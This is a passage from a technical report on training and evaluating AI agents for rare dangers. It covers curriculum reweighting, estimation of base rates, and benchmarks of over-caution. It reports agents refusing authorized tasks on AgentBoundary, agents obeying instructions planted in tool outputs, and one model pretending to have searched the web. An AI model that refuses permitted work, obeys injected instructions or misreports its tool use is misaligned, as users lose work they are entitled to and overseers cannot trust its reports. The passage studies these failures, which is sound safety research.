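The policy therefore maximizes its average reward under the deployment probabilities, P_dep(x | h), for each history h that the skewed mix produces. In the deletion example, suppose the trainer replays a live folder, the history has no evidence of whether it is live, and the agent deletes it. The belief model gives a 0.1% chance of live data, so the agent usually receives 1 and rarely −100, for an average of 0.899. If files changed last week, the chance is 2% and deleting earns about −1 on average, so the agent learns to ask. If the log names a reader, the chance is 100% and the agent receives −100 every time.

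Unlike importance weights, SAMPLR does not scale down the agent's updates from visibly live data. However, redrawing the hazard brings back the noise of rare events. When the agent has no evidence, the reward for deleting has the same variance as at natural rates, about 10. For a one-step task, the trainer could avoid this noise by giving the agent the average reward of 0.899 directly.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, if training reaches the equilibrium of the game, SAMPLR's final policy performs nearly as well in every scenario as the best policy for deployment frequencies. A guarantee that held only on average would be much weaker for rare hazards. An agent that always deletes visibly live data loses 100.8 in 0.1% of tasks, which is only about 0.1 per task, so it could still count as nearly optimal on average.

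### Tests on fruit and icy roads

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks, with 10 runs per method. The first is the fruit-choice game described earlier, with rewards of 3 for a correct apple and 10 for a correct banana. The agent must cross up to eight rooms to reach the fruit, kicking down locked doors on the way. The apple is correct in 70% of levels, so always choosing the apple earns 2.1 on average and always choosing the banana earns 3.0.

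Agents trained at deployment frequencies struggled to get through the rooms, and their average reward leveled off at about 1.0. The uncorrected curriculum did worst. It swung widely between levels where the apple was correct and levels where the banana was, and its agent never settled on one fruit. The corrected curriculum adapted the number of rooms but kept the apple correct 70% of the time. Its agent solved levels with more rooms and always chose the banana when it reached the end.

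Jiang and colleagues call this simpler correction *naive grounding*. The curriculum controls everything except the hidden hazard, which the trainer draws at its deployment frequency. Naive grounding is equivalent to SAMPLR in the fruit game because the hidden fact affects only the final reward, and the same is true of a deletion that ends the task. The methods differ when a hazard affects what happens during the episode, because naive grounding then can't give the agent extra practice at dealing with it.

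The second task was driving a simulated car on tracks with black ice, which the agent cannot see and on which it cannot accelerate or brake. Each track had its own probability of ice per section, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%, so ice in one section is evidence about the rest of the track. After 10 sections, two of them icy, the belief model's distribution becomes Beta(3, 23), and the expected probability rises to 3/26, about 12%. About one track in 2,100 (0.6^15) has an ice probability above 40%.

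The trained agents then drove on longer tracks modeled on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows their average returns:

| Ice rate per section | SAMPLR | Naive grounding | Random sampling | Uncorrected curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment distribution | 616 | 618 | 581 | 543 |
| 20% | 393 | 363 | 332 | 323 |
| 40% | 195 | 75 | 95 | 43 |
| 60% | −1 | −79 | −76 | −115 |
| 80% | −111 | −139 | −131 | −151 |

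At deployment frequencies, SAMPLR and naive grounding are tied, so the extra practice on ice did not make the agent too cautious. SAMPLR does better on very icy tracks, and at 40% and 60% ice its lead is too large to be chance. The uncorrected curriculum has the lowest average in every row. At deployment frequencies, though, it trails random sampling by 38, with standard errors of 21 and 23, so that difference alone is weak evidence.

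The uncorrected curriculum showed the agent less ice than random sampling did. Rewards in this task depend on how far and how fast the car drives, so there is more to gain or lose on a clear track. Estimated regret was probably higher there, which would explain why the curriculum favored clear tracks. In the deletion example, the larger rewards and losses are on live data, so the same method would oversample danger. Developers therefore need to count the hazards in a regret-driven mix, because it may not contain more than deployment does.

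SAMPLR's training runs took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods. SAMPLR also requires the deployment frequency of each hazard and a simulator that can restart from any state. For a software agent, a developer can often save and restore a computer's state, but resampling a hidden hazard is harder. The trainer would need to turn a live folder into a disposable one halfway through a task, for example, without contradicting any tool output the agent has already seen. The icy-road experiment used an exact belief model, so it doesn't show how well SAMPLR works with an approximate one.

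### Training on an agent's own failures

FATE, a method from Yin, Li and Wang's *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), builds the training data for each round from the language-model agent's latest mistakes. It runs the current agent on a set of tasks and keeps the episodes that fail an automatic check. Failures include following instructions an attacker planted in a tool's output, helping with a harmful request, and refusing a harmless one.

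The same agent then sees each failed episode with the checker's feedback and proposes eight corrected versions. The checker scores every proposal for security, usefulness, unnecessary refusal and valid use of tools. FATE discards proposals that fall below a minimum on any of the last three, then discards any that another proposal matches or beats on every score. The agent trains on the remaining proposals, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and the next round starts with its new failures.

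After two rounds, Qwen3-8B-Instruct followed planted instructions in 54.0% of held-out tasks, down from 81.2%. It completed the user's task despite the attack in 39.2%, up from 13.2%. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 71.9% to 12.5%, and unnecessary refusals fell from 10.4% to 8.2%.

The paper's abstract reports a 33.5% reduction in successful attacks compared with strong baselines, but that figure is relative to the original model. An existing tool filter, which restricts the agent's tools, reduced successful attacks to 55.2%, close to FATE's 54.0%. FATE's main advantage is that the agent completes more tasks, since it completed only 31.2% of attacked tasks with the tool filter.

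The training data matters as much as the choice of tasks. When Yin and colleagues trained the agent directly on its failed episodes, it imitated them, and the attack success rate rose to 83.4%. When they selected corrections by security score alone, attacks succeeded about as often as with FATE (55.2%), but the agent completed only 28.6% of attacked tasks. Because FATE also collects unnecessary refusals, an agent that becomes too cautious gets more examples of that mistake in the next round. This could limit the problem, but the balance between the two kinds of failure still comes from the test tasks rather than deployment.

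### Forgetting and noisy failure rates

An agent may lose a skill it has mastered, because a mastered stratum receives little training. The floor limits this loss and supplies the episodes that reveal it. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes versions of learning progress that prioritize tasks where performance deteriorates as well as those where it improves, so a forgotten skill gets more practice. If the measure counted only improvement, the stratum would get less practice as the agent got worse.

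Skills that the agent never fully learned can suffer too. *FEAST* (2026) describes a feedback loop in training language agents. Strata with strong learning signals get more episodes, which strengthens their signals further, while weaker strata get fewer chances to improve. FEAST groups tasks by the capability they need, gives every group some chance of being sampled, and reserves a budget for each group it selects. It concentrates that budget on prompts where the rewards vary. The paper reports better average performance than competing adaptive methods with the same number of attempts.

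Small strata cause a different problem, because their measured failure rates are noisy. With 16 strata of three tasks each and a true failure rate of 10% everywhere, each stratum has a 27% chance of at least one failure, which gives it a measured rate of 33% or more. In a typical round, about four strata show failures. The formula would divide all the training above the floor among those four, although all 16 need the same amount.

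Pooling similar tasks helps because estimates for individual tasks rest on too little evidence. *ARISE* (2026), a method for training agents, therefore groups tasks by the operations they require. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to use graphical interfaces, shifts practice toward weak areas only once at least two areas have reliable estimates. It also caps each area's share and returns any unused budget to ordinary sampling.

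Smoothing over several rounds also helps, but it delays the response. If each new measurement counts for 20% of the running estimate, the standard error for a stratum of three tasks falls from 17 percentage points to about 6. The estimate then takes about three rounds to reflect half of any real change, so an agent that suddenly started deleting visibly live data could keep doing so for several rounds before the mix fully adjusted.

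## Estimating how often agents meet danger in deployment

Importance weights depend on how often danger occurs in deployment, which developers have to estimate from records of real use. This is hard because danger is rare. A sample of 1,000 deletion tasks would contain about one case of live data, and a classifier that searches millions of tasks may flag far more safe tasks than dangerous ones. An estimate that is ten times too high can make an agent ask about everything. The rate can also change after developers measure it, because agents, users and attackers change.

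### Situations, actions and damage

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 deletion tasks, and 100 of them involve live data. The agent deletes the data without asking in 40 of those 100, and the data is restored from backups in 10 of those 40. The base rate of danger is 0.1%, the agent acts harmfully in 40% of dangerous situations, and 75% of its harmful actions cause lasting damage. Overall, 0.03% of tasks end in lasting damage.

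An importance weight uses only the base rate of dangerous situations. The chance that a harmful action causes damage should be part of the reward, because the loss for destroying live data should be an average over cases with and without a backup. The rate at which the agent acts harmfully should not be part of the weight or the reward, because training is meant to change that rate.

Published figures usually combine how often agents meet danger with how often they misbehave when they do. For example, OpenAI reports a misbehavior rate of 0.063% for GPT-6 Astra. Suppose all the misbehavior happened in dangerous situations. If the agent misbehaved in half of those situations, the base rate of danger would be about 0.13%. If it misbehaved in a tenth of them, the base rate would be 0.63%. In the deletion example, deleting without evidence is right at 0.13% but wrong at 0.63%.

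Using incident counts as the base rate also creates a feedback loop. As the agent improves, incidents become rarer and the estimated rate falls. The weights on dangerous cases then shrink, and the next version of the agent learns to take more risks.

### Reviewing a random sample of tasks

The simplest estimate comes from people reviewing a random sample of logged tasks. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random tasks contain no dangerous case is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

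$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a developer who finds no live data in 3,000 tasks can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives a figure consistent with this rule for a larger sample, reporting that a behavior with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

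To justify deleting without evidence, the developer needs to show that the rate of live cases is below the threshold of 0.198%. A sample of about 1,500 tasks is enough if it contains no live cases, but if the true rate is 0.1%, there is only a 22% chance of that. If the sample contains one live case, the developer needs about 2,400 tasks. At a true rate of 0.1%, a review of 10,000 tasks has about a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate is below the threshold.

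Measuring the rate precisely takes far more work. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of samples needed to estimate a probability μ with relative error ε:

$$N>\frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Estimating a danger rate of 0.1% with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 tasks. A developer who only has to decide whether the agent should delete or ask needs far fewer.

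These numbers are reliable only if the tasks are independent and the reviewers are right. Three thousand runs of one customer's nightly cleanup script are closer to one observation than to 3,000. Reviewers have to find out whether anyone still depended on the data, which the log may not show. If they wrongly label one disposable data set in a thousand as live, they double the estimated rate.

### Classifiers and targeted review

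A classifier can read far more tasks than people can, but when live cases are this rare, most of its alarms are false. If it flags 90% of live cases and 1% of disposable ones, then out of 100,000 tasks it flags 90 of the 100 live cases and 999 of the 99,900 disposable ones. The flagged share is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

The developer can correct for this. If the classifier flags a share s of live cases and a share f of disposable ones, and the true rate is r, then the flagged share is F = sr + f(1 − r). Solving for r gives

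$$r=\frac{F-f}{s-f}$$

Here that is (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01), which recovers 0.1%. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so the result is very sensitive to f. If the classifier actually flags 1.1% of disposable tasks and the developer believes it flags 1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, which is above the threshold for asking. If it flags 0.9%, the corrected rate is below zero. Measuring f to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 hand-checked disposable tasks, several times as many as a random review would need to settle the decision.

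The classifier is more useful for choosing which tasks people review. In the same logs, reviewers could check all 1,089 flagged tasks, finding the 90 live ones, and a random sample of the 98,911 unflagged tasks, which contain the other 10. If none of 2,750 sampled tasks is live, the rule of three puts the total rate in these logs below 0.198%. This takes about 3,800 reviews instead of 10,000 and has a similar chance of success, about 76%.

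This is oversampling with importance weights, applied to review instead of training. Each flagged task counts once, and each reviewed unflagged task counts 36 times. Finding one live case among the reviewed unflagged tasks would therefore raise the estimate from 0.09% to about 0.13%, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from cases the classifier may have missed. Williams and colleagues suggest, but have not tried, a similar method for rare failures of new models, in which developers would skew the sample toward likely failures and then correct for the bias.

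### What a tenfold error does to the agent

Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the developer trains on the 10% mix with weights based on an assumed rate. The agent's only evidence is a recent change to the files, which appears in 20% of live cases and 2% of disposable ones. Seeing such a change multiplies the odds that the data is live by ten.

| Assumed rate | Weight, live | Weight, disposable | What the agent learns | Average reward in deployment | Live data sets destroyed per 100,000 tasks |
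|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 1.11 | always delete | 0.899 | 100 |
| 0.1% (correct) | 0.01 | 1.11 | ask if the files changed | 0.915 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.10 | always ask | 0.800 | 0 |

The weights on disposable data barely change, while the weight on live data changes by the full factor of ten. Overestimating the rate lowers average reward about seven times as much as underestimating it, even though underestimating leads to 20 more data sets being destroyed. This is because overestimating makes the agent ask unnecessary questions, which slightly lower the reward in nearly every task, while underestimating changes decisions only when the evidence is moderately strong. The comparison assumes that 100 is the right loss for destroying live data. If the real loss were much larger, underestimating would be the worse mistake.

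An error in the estimated rate matters mainly when it crosses the threshold at which the best action changes. If the developer can show that the rate lies between 0.02% and 0.15%, an agent with no other evidence should delete, whatever the exact rate. When the danger is visible, a wrong rate doesn't change the best action.

### What studies of real traffic have measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is one of the few public studies of what agents do in real use. Anthropic used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled at random from its public API traffic. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

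The 0.8% is the share of tool calls that are irreversible, and irreversible actions are not always dangerous. One of Anthropic's examples is sending an email to a customer, which is often what the user wanted. The share of tasks that include an irreversible call depends on how those calls are distributed. If each task involves 50 calls and irreversible ones occur independently, 33% of tasks would contain at least one. If they cluster in a few kinds of work, the share would be much lower. Sampling by call also favors long tasks. If half of all tasks take 100 calls and half take 5, about 95% of the sampled calls come from the long ones.

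For privacy reasons, Anthropic could not inspect the records by hand, but it checked its classifier on internal data. The classifier was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably below 73%. Anthropic also expects that many of the riskiest groups of calls, such as those that steal access keys, were safety tests and not real work. A developer who included these calls in its count would overestimate how often ordinary users put agents in danger.

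Williams and colleagues directly estimated how often a new model would misbehave. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the failures. The conversations contain dangerous requests at their natural frequency, so the researchers didn't have to estimate that frequency separately.

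Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with what happened after release. Among kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts chosen because they had caused failures, got 7 of 13. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

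The method may work less well for agents. The study's main forecasts left out API traffic, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files. To make the method usable by researchers outside AI companies, Sheahan and Carroll also tried it with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were within about a factor of three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Public chat logs are therefore a poor guide to the dangers that agents meet.

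### Forecasting harmful behavior from small tests

A developer who knows how often danger arises may still need to know how often the agent will act harmfully in it, including in situations too rare to appear in tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast this from a small set of queries (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would produce the harmful behavior, even if it never did so in the test. They then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability among many more queries.

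The prediction relies on a pattern in which each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by roughly the same factor, where p is the probability that the query produces the behavior. Suppose p is 0.001% for the riskiest query in 100 and 0.01% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 7.4 and then 5.9, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should produce the behavior about 0.3% of the time.

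Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, the forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

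The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it can't estimate how often danger arises. A developer could apply it to a random sample of dangerous scenarios from the logs and combine the result with how often such scenarios occur. But the study used written requests and multiple-choice questions, and an agent's behavior over a long task may not follow the same pattern.

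### Estimating failure rates in a simulator

If a simulator can generate the hazards, importance sampling can estimate how often a finished agent fails. The ideal is to simulate only episodes that end in failure, each in proportion to its natural probability:

$$q^*(\tau)=\frac{\mathbf{1}[\tau\text{ fails}]\;p(\tau)}{\mu}$$

The ideal sampling distribution, q\*, would produce only failures, each with probability p(τ)/μ, where τ is an episode, p(τ) its natural probability and μ the failure rate. Every failure would have the same weight, p/q\* = μ, so a single episode would give the exact answer. But constructing q\* requires knowing μ, so the algorithms approach it in steps. They simulate a batch of episodes, treat the ones that came closest to failing as failures, and make similar disturbances more likely in the next batch. They tighten the definition of failure as they go, until it matches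 the real one.

Corso and colleagues tested this on a controller that balances a pendulum while random forces push it. The controller fails about twice in 100,000 runs. An ordinary simulation of 50,000 runs would produce about one failure on average, and the average error in its estimate of the failure rate was about as large as the rate itself. Their best versions reduced the error to about 10% of the rate. When the forces could take any value, these versions needed several sampling distributions, because a single one usually learned to make the pendulum fall in only one direction and so gave about half the true rate.

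Xu and colleagues, in their paper on evaluating finished policies, estimated the crash rate of a simulated car turning left across traffic. The true rate was 1.7 in a million. They report that their method converged within about 1,000 episodes, whereas ordinary simulation would need about 1.76 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The estimate is still rough, because its standard deviation over five runs was 2.9 in a million, larger than the rate itself. A competing method produced many more crashes than ordinary simulation but estimated the rate at almost zero, probably because it found only some of the ways to crash.

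Both methods require the natural probability of every disturbance. Corso and colleagues knew how likely each force on the pendulum was because they had chosen the probabilities themselves. For the deletion agent, the developer is trying to estimate the natural probability of live data. A simulator can show how often the agent destroys live data if live data turns up at an assumed rate of 0.1%, but if the real rate is 1%, the answer is ten times too low. Corso and colleagues' methods also failed in early tests with many variables to control at each step, which makes them hard to apply to hazards made of files and text.

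### Why the rate doesn't stay constant

An agent's behavior changes which situations it meets. An agent that copies data into a new folder may later be asked to delete that folder, and users may give bigger jobs to an agent that interrupts them less. Williams and colleagues measured one version of this effect by replaying conversations that had started with an older model. With everything else fixed, using the older model's conversations changed misbehavior rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. The effect could be larger for agents, which can influence their surroundings over hundreds of tool calls.

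Attackers also respond to the agent. If it learns to ignore instructions planted in emails, they may plant them in web pages instead. The logs only show which attacks people tried on the previous version, and an attack may be rare in them only because it didn't work. Jones and colleagues warn that their own forecasts may not cover the ways adversaries adapt.

The rate of danger can also change because the mix of users changes, even if no individual user behaves differently. Anthropic found that people new to its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. As an invented example, suppose that live data appears in 0.05% of new users' deletion tasks and 0.25% of experienced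 users' tasks. If three-quarters of tasks come from new users, the overall rate is 0.1%. If three-quarters come from experienced users, it is 0.2%, just above the threshold at which the agent should start asking. The mix of users can change quickly. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

The work agents do also changes over time. In an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. More valuable work may involve more data that people depend on, though the analysis didn't measure this.

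Rates of misbehavior also drift. For the typical category in Williams and colleagues' data, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. They suggest that the most recent traffic may give better forecasts than a long history, but recent traffic contains fewer cases of rare dangers. If reviewers check 10,000 random deletion tasks a week and find about 10 that involve live data, chance alone gives the weekly rate an error of about 30%. Pooling four weeks halves the error, but the estimate then takes longer to reflect a change in the rate.

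## Agents that act as if danger were common

An over-cautious agent refuses, stops or asks when it is allowed to act and acting would be better, given how often danger occurs in deployment. Some current agents seem to behave this way when a task sounds dangerous. On the *AgentBoundary* benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. Oversampling dangerous situations in training could cause this, but so could a reaction to alarming words, a harsh penalty for harm or a grader that scores refusals too highly. No published experiment seems to have separated the effect of the training mix from these other causes in an agent.

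### When caution is excessive

Whether caution is excessive depends on what the agent could have known when it made its choice. Suppose that after history h the agent takes a cautious action a, while the best permitted action was b. The cost of its over-caution is

$$C(h)=V_{\text{dep}}(b\mid h)-V_{\text{dep}}(a\mid h)$$

where V_dep is the average reward at deployment frequencies. If the cost is zero, the caution was justified. An agent that asks about data when it has no evidence pays 0.899 − 0.8 = 0.099.

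Even the best possible agent asks many questions that turn out to be unnecessary. In the earlier example, it checks whether anyone has read the data in the past 90 days and asks only if someone has. Someone has read 20% of disposable data sets and 96% of live ones, so 99.5% of the agent's questions concern disposable data. Asking is still right, because the chance that the data is live when someone has read it is 0.48%, above the threshold of 0.198%. A test that counted every unnecessary question as over-caution would penalize this agent in a fifth of its tasks.

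An agent may also leave a task undone because it doesn't know how to do it. *How Brittle is Agent Safety* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 60 harmless tasks, first letting them choose their own tools and then giving them the right tool for each step. Qwen3-32B wrongly refused 19% to 22% of the tasks when it had to choose and 8% to 10% when it didn't, so about half of its apparent caution was probably failed planning. GPT-5-Mini refused more often when it was given the tools, 30% to 35% of the time compared with 8% to 10%, which failed planning can't explain.

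Other agents overreact to particular words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program that resembles a violent request. Bayes' rule shows how this mistake differs from expecting danger everywhere:

$$\ln \text{odds}(\text{danger}\mid h)=\ln \text{odds}(\text{danger})+\ln L(h)$$

An agent that learned a base rate of 10% instead of 0.1% adds ln 111, about 4.7, to its log-odds of danger in every situation. An agent that misreads "kill" as a sign of danger overestimates the evidence L(h) only when that word appears. The wrong base rate therefore makes an agent too cautious wherever danger is ambiguous, not only in requests that contain a particular word.

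### Four versions of one task

*AgentBoundary* tries to separate these cases by giving agents four versions of the same task. A language model starts with a harmful task and disguises it as routine work without changing the harmful action. It also turns the original into a similar but lawful task, then adds alarming language to the lawful version. One set of tasks involves a $50,000 invoice and a company's budget log:

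| Version | What the user asks for | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | Add a falsified invoice and upload the log to mislead auditors | Don't do it |
| Routine-looking but unauthorized | Adjust the invoice "for internal alignment purposes" and upload the log before an audit | Don't do it |
| Plainly lawful | Add a mock invoice for testing and save the log in a sandbox | Do it |
| Risky-looking but authorized | "Inject a fabricated invoice" and quarantine the "manipulated log" in a sandbox | Do it |

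A sandbox is an isolated copy of a system where changes do no harm. The vendor, the amount and the general workflow stay the same, so an agent has to work out what the action will do.

The benchmark has 1,000 such families, or 4,000 tasks. Its developers tested 14 standalone models and three more configurations in which a model worked inside existing agent software. A language model read each full run and scored its helpfulness and the safety of its tool calls separately from 0 to 3, with 2 or more counting as a pass. On the harmful versions, a refusal can pass on helpfulness.

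Human annotators checked 2,787 families, including ones outside the final set. They confirmed the intended contrast between the risky-looking lawful version and the routine-looking harmful one in 98.0% of judgments. Four people independently relabeled 100 families, and pairs of them agreed on 92.2% to 99.5% of the answers, depending on the question.

| System | Risky-looking authorized tasks completed | Routine-looking unauthorized tasks handled safely |
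|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 28.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | 45.6% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

The two Qwen models give the best evidence that the low completion rates come from caution. The standard version completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks and the "uncensored" version completed 90.2%, so a model of that size can do them. The uncensored version also handled far fewer of the unauthorized tasks safely.

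Claude Opus 4.8's overall helpfulness pass rate, 80.3% across all tasks, also supports this conclusion. If nearly every run received a score, its pass rates on the four versions must add up to about 321%. It passed 40.4% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, and the two harmful versions can add at most 200%, so it must have completed at least 81% of the plainly lawful tasks. Alarming language therefore seems to have lowered its pass rate by at least 40 percentage points. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives a minimum of only 35%, which is too low to determine how much of that model's low score comes from the wording.

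An incompetent agent can look safe. SmolLM3-3B, for example, handled 78.7% of the unauthorized tasks safely, but its overall pass rate for helpfulness was 2.6%, even though that measure gives credit for refusing harmful tasks.

The software around a model also affects how cautious it is. OpenClaw's instructions push the model to keep using tools until the task is finished. GPT-5.5 completed 8.5 percentage points more of the risky-looking tasks in OpenClaw than in Codex, OpenAI's coding software. DeepSeek Harness had the opposite effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed about 10 points fewer of these tasks and handled 11 points more of the unauthorized ones safely. The models weren't retrained for these comparisons, so an agent's caution doesn't depend only on its training mix.

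### Limits of the benchmark

GPT-5.5 failed 71.3% of the authorized tasks that looked risky. This is an upper limit on its rate of over-refusal, because it includes every kind of failure. *AgentBoundary* counts a failure as over-refusal only if the agent refuses, stops or avoids a necessary step although a safe way to finish exists, and the run contains evidence that the agent misjudged the risk or its permission.

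The helpfulness scores are also uncertain. When two people scored the same run for helpfulness, they gave the same score only 49.6% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the safety of the tool calls. The language model's helpfulness scores were within one point of the human scores in 91.0% of comparisons. But a score of 1 fails and a score of 2 passes, so a one-point difference can change whether a run counts as a success. Small differences in helpfulness between systems may not mean much.

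In the benchmark's formal setup, an agent can only call a tool, give a final answer or stop, so asking the user a question would end the task and probably count as a failure. In the deletion example, asking earns 0.8 of the reward for a successful deletion. If a benchmark gives no credit for asking, a reasonable question scores the same as a refusal.

The developers deliberately wrote alarming language into the lawful tasks, which removes the real-life link between such language and harmful intent. In one task, the user tells the agent to "penetrate" a school's bulletin system and "zero in on" a student, but only wants a notice praising her achievements. Few people would phrase that request this way. If even 1% of real requests with such wording came from an intruder, and the harm were as bad as destroying live data, asking first would be right, though refusing outright would be harder to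 justify.

A language model also simulates the tools, so the details it invents can affect the outcome. In two published runs of the harmful version of the bulletin task, the student's ID number and major differed. The agent that refused cited her major, French literature, among its reasons. That agent also used a module that edits its reasoning, so the difference in majors may not have decided the outcome.

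The results don't show how often agents are over-cautious in ordinary work. Every family starts from a harmful task, and 507 of the 1,000 concern cybercrime. The developers say these counts are not meant to match how often such tasks occur in real use.

### Whether oversampling made agents over-cautious

Oversampling can explain these results only if the agents trained on mixes with too much danger, the danger was ambiguous, and the agents' behavior follows the mix. The evidence for each condition is incomplete.

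Developers rarely publish their training mixes. The clearest published mix is for Beam, which is not among the 17 configurations. An agent may also have learned its caution outside agent training. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests in text without tool calls, then tested whether they would call tools for harmful requests. Harmful calls fell by 19.6 to 61.5 percentage points in three models, which still made 94.9% to 99.0% of harmless calls. Llama-3.2-3B's harmless calls fell to 80.7%, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools for harmless requests. This was a pilot with one random seed, but it suggests that text-only training can make some agents over-cautious while barely affecting how others handle harmless requests.

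The danger in the risky-looking tasks is only partly ambiguous. The invoice task includes a claim that the log will stay in a sandbox. If the agent believes this, it can tell how dangerous the task is, and the training mix shouldn't change the best response. But a dishonest user could make the same claim, so the agent may treat it as weak evidence. A high learned base rate of danger could then make it more likely to refuse. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused the bulletin request without calling any tools, so it never looked for evidence about whether it had permission.

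A high base rate can't explain everything that model did. It also completed the harmful version of the same task, publishing a notice that mocked the student with cultural stereotypes. Expecting danger everywhere should make an agent more cautious about both versions. The model was too cautious only about the authorized one, which suggests that it misread the words. The developers chose this family to illustrate their method, so it may not be typical, but the model also failed 55.0% of the authorized tasks with alarming language and handled 17.8% of the disguised harmful tasks unsafely.

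Beam provides the best evidence from a real training run that a model's caution depends on the mix of harmful and harmless tasks it trains on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a shift toward refusal during reinforcement learning that recurred across training iterations and was partly reversed by the next training stage. The safety environment had five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so a model that refused everything would have passed about 83% of them. That makes blanket refusal an easy way to score well early in training, even when the danger is visible. But the mix is not the only factor, since a larger teacher trained on the same data refused harmless requests about half as often. Also, most of Beam's safety tasks were single requests, not agent work.

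Other results don't fit the simple account that agents learn danger is common and become cautious in all their work. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle both images and text were worse at refusing harmful requests when they had tools. Their failure rate was 5.7 percentage points higher on average, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

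Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave agents up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. All seven models became safer after these tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe responses rose from 5.7% to 57.8%. An agent that estimated danger from what it had seen in the session should have become less wary instead. Most of the gain remained when the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with other text but kept the users' requests. They suggest that ordinary tasks put the model in the role of an agent. The requests were meant to be recognizably harmful, though, so the result is weaker evidence about ambiguous danger.

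No published experiment seems to have trained copies of an agent with different shares of dangerous tasks, keeping everything else the same, and then measured over-caution. The closest studies are the puzzle experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, which involved no danger and no tools, and the study of Arabic chat models, which varied the share of refusals but used supervised learning.

The deletion example shows what such an experiment could look for. A developer would train four copies with the same tasks, rewards and graders, without importance weights, and test them on folders that give different amounts of reassurance. Agents that learned the best policy for their mix would act as follows:

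| Live data in training | No evidence | Unread for 90 days | Unread, and the project has closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | delete | delete | delete |
| 1% | ask | delete | delete |
| 10% | ask | ask | delete |
| 50% | ask | ask | ask |

Real agents would probably change more gradually. But if the four copies behaved alike, the training mix would probably not be the cause of their caution.

### Other explanations

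The best-supported alternative explanation is that models react to alarming words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces unnecessary refusals to harmless phrases in harmful training prompts, which a model comes to treat as signs of harm. It proposes adding harmless training examples that contain those phrases. In one test on Llama 2, adding general harmless instructions sharply increased refusals of harmless prompts, while the matched examples kept these refusals much lower and still improved safety. The type of harmless data seems to have mattered more than the amount. An agent trained on a balanced mix of dangerous and harmless situations could still treat words like "inject" or "penetrate" as signs of harm.

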